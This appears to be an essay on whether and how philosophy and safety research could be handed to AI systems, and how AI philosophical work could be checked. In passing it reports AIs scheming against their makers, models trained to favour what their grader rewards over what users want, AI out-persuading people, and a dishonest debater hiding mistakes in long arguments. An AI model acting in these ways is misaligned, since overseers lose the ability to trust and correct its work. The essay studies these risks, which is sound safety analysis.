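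Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, sets out a plan for handing safety research and strategy to AIs when time is short. These AIs would be only slightly more capable than the job requires, because smarter ones would be more likely to scheme against their makers. The hope is that they would start in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning they would be good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned than themselves. If they do, the author gives them a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over other dangers, such as a month. The author also warns that a rushed handover is hugely risky and that having more time would be much better.

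Under Redwood Research's plan, people would keep control of decisions about long-term values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the rest of the universe. But they might keep it only in name. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of a child king who trusts his grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king still has the final say, but someone trying to predict whether he will invade a neighbour would need to study the vizier.

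By 2026 Dai wanted people to wait for better thinkers rather than for a list of answers. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that people are too flawed to build or oversee extremely powerful AI. He says they have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy without realising it, are easy to manipulate, and rarely admit how much they care about status. He hopes they can fix these flaws because they have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" on them over a very long time.

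The philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed a similar period called the Long Reflection, replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He thinks this reflection should come before superintelligence and ideally last for thousands of years. He calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable share of what the future could hold. But Ord would reduce the immediate risks before reflecting, whereas Dai doubts that anyone can be secure while people might still end the process early out of overconfidence.

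Other people doubt that there is a correct metaphilosophy to wait for. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why so few people work on the subject. One commenter suspected that people make up ways of doing philosophy, and expected to learn more by building a company, where he could see from the results when he was wrong. Another reader pointed out that delegating philosophy to AI could be more dangerous if no way of doing it is correct, because even a clever AI couldn't discover a correct way, so people would have to decide which way they endorse before handing philosophy over.

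These views lead to very different lists of what to settle first:

| View | Settle before handing over | Leave until later |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The AI's values, decision theory and starting probabilities | Anything a self-improving AI will correct by itself, such as physics |
| Dai's white-box design | How philosophy works | Particular philosophical questions |
| Dai in 2026 | The flaws that make people unfit to build or oversee powerful AI | Superintelligence itself |
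| Christiano | How to make an AI defer to people, and how to test it | Decision theory, starting probabilities and ethics |
| Bostrom | Urgent questions, such as AI safety | Philosophical and mathematical questions that can wait |
| Carlsmith | How to stop AIs going rogue and, very soon, what counts as manipulation | Most other philosophy, including metaethics and consciousness |
| Redwood Research | Whether the AIs are scheming, and whether they do good work that people can't check | Long-term questions of value, which people would still decide |

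### From history to advice

Even if answers nearly always come before methods, it doesn't follow that people should answer philosophical questions before giving them to AI. People walked to work long before there were buses, but that isn't a reason to walk to work before taking a bus. We would also need a reason to think that using a method early would go badly.

One possible reason to solve philosophy first is that builders may be able to judge an AI's philosophy only by comparing its answers with ones they already trust. But those trusted answers can be to different questions from the ones they want to hand over. AlphaFold's builders needed thousands of measured protein shapes, but not the shapes of the proteins they wanted to predict. So this is a reason to solve only enough philosophy to test an AI, which may be a small part of the subject and not the most important part.

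Waiting is also risky, because something else could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose handing philosophy to AI now has a 20 per cent chance of causing a permanent disaster, and another year of philosophy would cut this to 19 per cent. If the chance of some other catastrophe during that year is 0.5 per cent, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 per cent to 0.995 × 81, or about 80.6 per cent. If the chance of another catastrophe is 2 per cent, waiting lowers it to about 79.4 per cent. Waiting is better only if that chance is below about 1.2 per cent. If philosophers need ten years to make the same progress, the threshold falls to about 0.12 per cent a year.

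I have invented these numbers, but much of the disagreement is about what the real ones are.

Someone who expects rival developers to cause a disaster soon has a reason to hand philosophy to AI early, even if Yudkowsky is right about history. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running series of short posts, Dai estimates that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, based on slow progress in metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. Few people expect AI developers to wait that long by default, so his position depends on a long pause in AI development, without which a solution would probably come too late.

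It also matters whether people can undo their mistakes. If they could catch and correct half of the disasters in the example with little loss, the chance of a permanent one would be 10 per cent now and 9.5 per cent after another year of philosophy. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the other risks were below about 0.55 per cent a year. Christiano's and Carlsmith's plans both rely on this kind of correction. In the Forethought interview, Dai and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed the related question of whether a good future requires people to converge on the same philosophy or only to design good institutions.

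Answering every important question correctly in advance is hard even for people who are good at each one. If they have an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each of five questions right, they have only about a 33 per cent chance of getting all five right. Dai has suggested reducing the number of questions that need answers by designing safety measures that would turn out acceptably on every plausible view, for example whether or not there are moral facts.

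Correcting a mistake doesn't always repair the harm it caused. If AI systems can suffer, a company that wrongly assumes they can't could change its policy later but couldn't undo the suffering it had already caused. Carlsmith may be right that people can put off a full theory of consciousness without losing control of the future, but they would have to answer part of the question now to know how much harm they are doing in the meantime.

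## What AI systems can do in philosophy and how their answers could be checked

Any plan to hand philosophy to AI assumes that AI systems will be good at it, or at least that people will notice if they aren't. The builders of earlier systems mostly relied on solved examples or automatic ways to check answers, and philosophy is short of both. Ethics has no set of accepted answers comparable to the 170,000 protein structures used to train AlphaFold, and no program can check whether an action is wrong the way Lean checks a mathematical proof.

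### Is philosophy a science like the others?

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than philosophers suppose. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, sets out his view and what it would mean for AI. Williamson considers philosophy, like mathematics, a science but not a natural science. He thinks it differs from physics or kidney medicine no more than they differ from each other, that its methods overlap with theirs, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers. If he is right, AIs that can do the other sciences should also be able to do philosophy, and many copies could work on parts of a problem at once.

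The post contrasts this with a June 2023 comment by Dai. He argued that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods of the two don't look very similar. He therefore found it suspicious that the same AI techniques should happen to work equally well for both. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but isn't confident.

One commenter pointed out that mathematics has formal logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for prediction that considers every computable explanation and favours simpler ones. These are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. Another commenter thought philosophy differs from physics because physicists can settle what their terms mean and move on, while philosophers also have to ask how people form categories. Someone replied that every science relies on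 words and concepts, so this is only a difference of degree.

Dai's argument looks weaker than it did in 2023, because engineers have since built theorem-proving systems without first working out how mathematicians think of proofs. But those engineers had a great deal of human mathematics to train the systems on, and some had a proof checker.

Williamson's view is also less reassuring than it sounds, because philosophy could be an ordinary science and still be one of the last that AI masters. Sciences differ a lot in how easily anyone can check an answer, and AI has advanced fastest where checking is easy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

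### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

An AI system may need many concrete examples to learn philosophy. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, suggests that philosophical reasoning is largely a search for concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately, as "atom" and "molecule" did for chemistry. He thinks this search takes many examples, and that good concepts also have to work on examples they weren't designed for. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. This fitted materials that lose weight when they burn, but metals gain weight, so the phlogiston in them had to have negative weight.

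Scales settled that question, but shock at a moral principle's verdict on a new case doesn't settle whether the principle is wrong, because the people who are shocked may be mistaken.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. He thought machine learning might handle evaluation. The other two parts looked much harder to him, because there are few examples of important new ideas to learn from, and the changes happen inside people's heads, where nobody can record them.

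In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues directly tested the evaluation of arguments. They reasoned that people who disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total welfare, can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. They collected 951 critiques of short arguments, and experts rated each critique for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how much it weakened the argument.

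One of the arguments claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1 out of 1. A weaker critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks she is wrong can accept it. The experts gave the weaker critique 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9.

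The researchers then checked whether models ranked critiques of the same argument in the same order as their main rater, Emery Cooper. If Cooper gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.3 and a model ranked the lower one higher, the error was the difference, 0.6. If the model's order matched Cooper's, the error was zero. GPT-5, the best model they tested, had an average error of 0.080, a little less than half the 0.173 for random scores.

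These models are more than a year old, so their scores are out of date. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code and that it didn't carry over, which gives some support to Dai's suspicion.

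Their dataset also has weaknesses as a test. The long critiques the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always strong, so a model could score well by recognising their style. And a model that matched Cooper perfectly would also match any mistakes she made.

Enlarging the dataset would be easier than showing that the raters were right. At ten minutes each, rating 170,000 short critiques would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 people working for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford.

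### Results from 2026

Newer tests also suggest that judging arguments is difficult. *ArgBench* (2026) combines 46 tasks that involve finding, analysing and writing arguments. Across five families of models, judging the quality of arguments was the hardest skill, although step-by-step reasoning did help here.

Other tests can be graded without deciding which philosophical view is correct, just as a teacher can mark an essay on Kant without deciding whether Kant was right. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that judges who read the same laws can reach different decisions because they disagree about what law is. Their benchmark tests how well models understand and apply different views of what law is.

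The most recent evidence on open-ended research comes from outside philosophy. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

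*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found a similar weakness in finance and accounting. A model's verdict on a submitted paper helped predict whether a journal would publish it, but the verdict was informative about whether the work was correct, not whether it was important. Most submissions are correct, and importance often decides which ones are published. Human referees also find importance hard to judge and often disagree about the same paper. Philosophers may find it even harder, since they have no later data to show whether an idea was worth pursuing.

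AI systems can write publishable philosophy. In the summer of 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, like a "heavy-handed supervisor" with a doctoral student. The article is therefore better evidence that AI can write philosophy than that it can come up with new ideas. The journal soon banned AI-authored work, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

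In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) is optimistic about AI's future in the subject, but wrote in October that there were "no well-documented instances" of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. A better test is under way in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, whose entrants had until the end of October to submit essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced them. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

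Even expert judges may not apply a fixed standard. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. As the scholars came to recognise that AI was competent at the formal side of philosophy, they drew a sharper line around what they considered genuinely philosophical. They may have changed their standard just to exclude what AI could do, or the new systems may have helped them see what had been missing. It is hard to tell which, with only 16 people and no accepted definition of good philosophy.

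### Why approval is weak evidence

If experts are the only check, developers will probably train systems to satisfy them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied the effects of this kind of training, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another. The later versions more often did what the grader favored.

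In mathematics, a system optimized only to get its output accepted by Lean, a proof checker, still has to produce a valid proof. But if a panel of philosophers judges its arguments, the system can win their approval with either a correct argument or one they happen to like, and the second may be easier to produce.

AI systems are also getting better at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study didn't test philosophers, but nobody has shown that they are immune to AI persuasion.

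Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a panel approves 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Approval then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50 to 75 per cent. If a more persuasive system gets the panel to approve 95 per cent of right answers and 85 per cent of wrong ones, the panel approves more answers overall, but its approval raises the chance that an answer is right only to about 53 per cent.

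The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that an expert's choice to develop a view, and to word it in a particular way, itself gives readers evidence that the view deserves attention. An expert who only approves a finished text from an AI provides less evidence of this kind.

### Formal proofs

Software that checks mathematical proofs can also check some philosophical arguments. For example, Lean could confirm a proof that Arrhenius's five conditions on populations can't all hold, regardless of how persuasive the AI system that wrote it is. Strohmaier expects AI to do best in areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence. AI systems could translate large numbers of published theories into logic and search for counterexamples, which would take people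 far too long.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a working prototype, Pensatura, that combines formal and informal checks. For each argument, it records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, which can itself be objected to. Lean checks the arguments that are written in formal language. So far the system deals only with philosophical questions about AI research.

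A valid proof can still leave the philosophical question open. Lean would accept the argument about Aunt Dahlia because the conclusion follows from the premises. The experts rated highly the critique that the second premise isn't purely factual, but the proof is valid whether or not it is. Similarly, a proof about populations shows that we have to give up one of the conditions, but not which one.

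### A rediscovery test

Another possible check is to withhold a result that philosophers already accept and see whether a system finds it. Yudkowsky similarly tested would-be AI researchers on a puzzle he thought he had solved.

Gettier's 1963 objection to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief would make a good test. It could work like this:

1. Developers train a system only on text from before 1963.
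2. They give it several definitions, including justified true belief and some that nobody has overturned, such as the definition of a prime number.
3. They ask whether each definition is correct, without hinting that any of them has a counterexample.
4. Philosophers judge the answers without knowing which came from the system and which from people.

The test includes sound definitions to catch systems that object to everything. To pass, a system has to accept those definitions and also describe a case where someone has a justified true belief but not knowledge.

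Even this simple test has practical problems. Bertrand Russell published the stopped-clock example in 1948, though he didn't use it to attack this definition, so developers would have to decide whether to remove it. Leaving it in would give the system a large hint. There is also much less text from before 1963 than today's models learn from, so the tested system would probably be weaker than the one people want to use. Developers could instead train on modern text and try to remove every trace of Gettier, but philosophers have discussed his cases so widely that some traces would probably survive.

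One success could be luck, so the testers would need many such discoveries. If they found 20 and the system rediscovered 16, its true success rate on discoveries of this kind could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent.

A perfect score would still be little evidence of how well a system handles kinds of problem that nobody has noticed, because the test includes only problems that people have recognised, worked on and come to agree about. In 1960, a system using Savage's theory would have done well on a test covering all sorts of gambles. The test wouldn't have included Newcomb's problem, which Nozick didn't publish until 1969, so the high score wouldn't have revealed that Savage's theory doesn't explain what it means for a choice to affect something.

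In the comments on Dai's 2019 essay, a reader suggested building better and better models of philosophy and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning held back for testing. Dai objected that the models could fail on entire classes of philosophical problems without anyone finding out, because nobody would know to test the models on them.

### Agreement between systems

The reader hoped that if the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could eventually trust them. The models' answers wouldn't need to be identical, as long as each model rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous.

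Agreement between AI systems is stronger evidence for an answer when their mistakes are independent. Suppose three systems each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent and all three give the same answer, it is right about 93 per cent of the time. If they all learned the answer from the same source, it is right only 70 per cent of the time, no better than one system's answer. If they rely on a shared source for half the questions and are independent on the rest, an answer they all give is right about 76 per cent of the time.

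AI companies train their models on much of the same writing, so the models are likely to share mistakes. This makes agreement between them hard to interpret, for example in decision theory. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld and colleagues separated questions with an uncontroversial answer from questions on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second. A better understanding of the subject may lead to that theory, or the more capable models may have been trained on more of the online discussions where its advice to take one box in Newcomb's problem is popular.

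The amount of agreement should also be compared with what chance would produce. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the same kind of questions to measure how similar two systems are, and notes that two systems answering at random would agree about 34 per cent of the time. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave various models the questionnaire from Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers. Results like his can show where models differ from one another and from philosophers. Disagreement is often more useful than agreement, because if two systems give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong.

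### Structured debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another check in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each tries to expose flaws in the other's case, and a person decides who won. They hope that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one, which would let a judge reach the right answer without being able to find it alone.

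Debate has worked where the experimenters knew the answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Two models that could see the text argued for different answers, and the judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In a debate about whether lying is ever right, neither side can quote a text that would settle the matter.

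Philosophical debates may also have no natural end. Dai suggests that a proof can settle any debate in mathematics, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, but that no fixed number of rounds may be enough for philosophy. He compares philosophers to a computer that can keep revising its answer. The computer may eventually settle on the right one, but someone looking at the screen can't tell whether it already has.

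A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in a very long argument. If an argument has 100 steps and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 37 per cent. An honest opponent may be fairly sure that the argument fails without being able to say where, and each step looks fine to the judge. Cooper and colleagues asked their raters to score clarity partly for this reason. Rewarding clarity makes it harder to win by confusing people, but it would also count against a correct argument that people can't follow.
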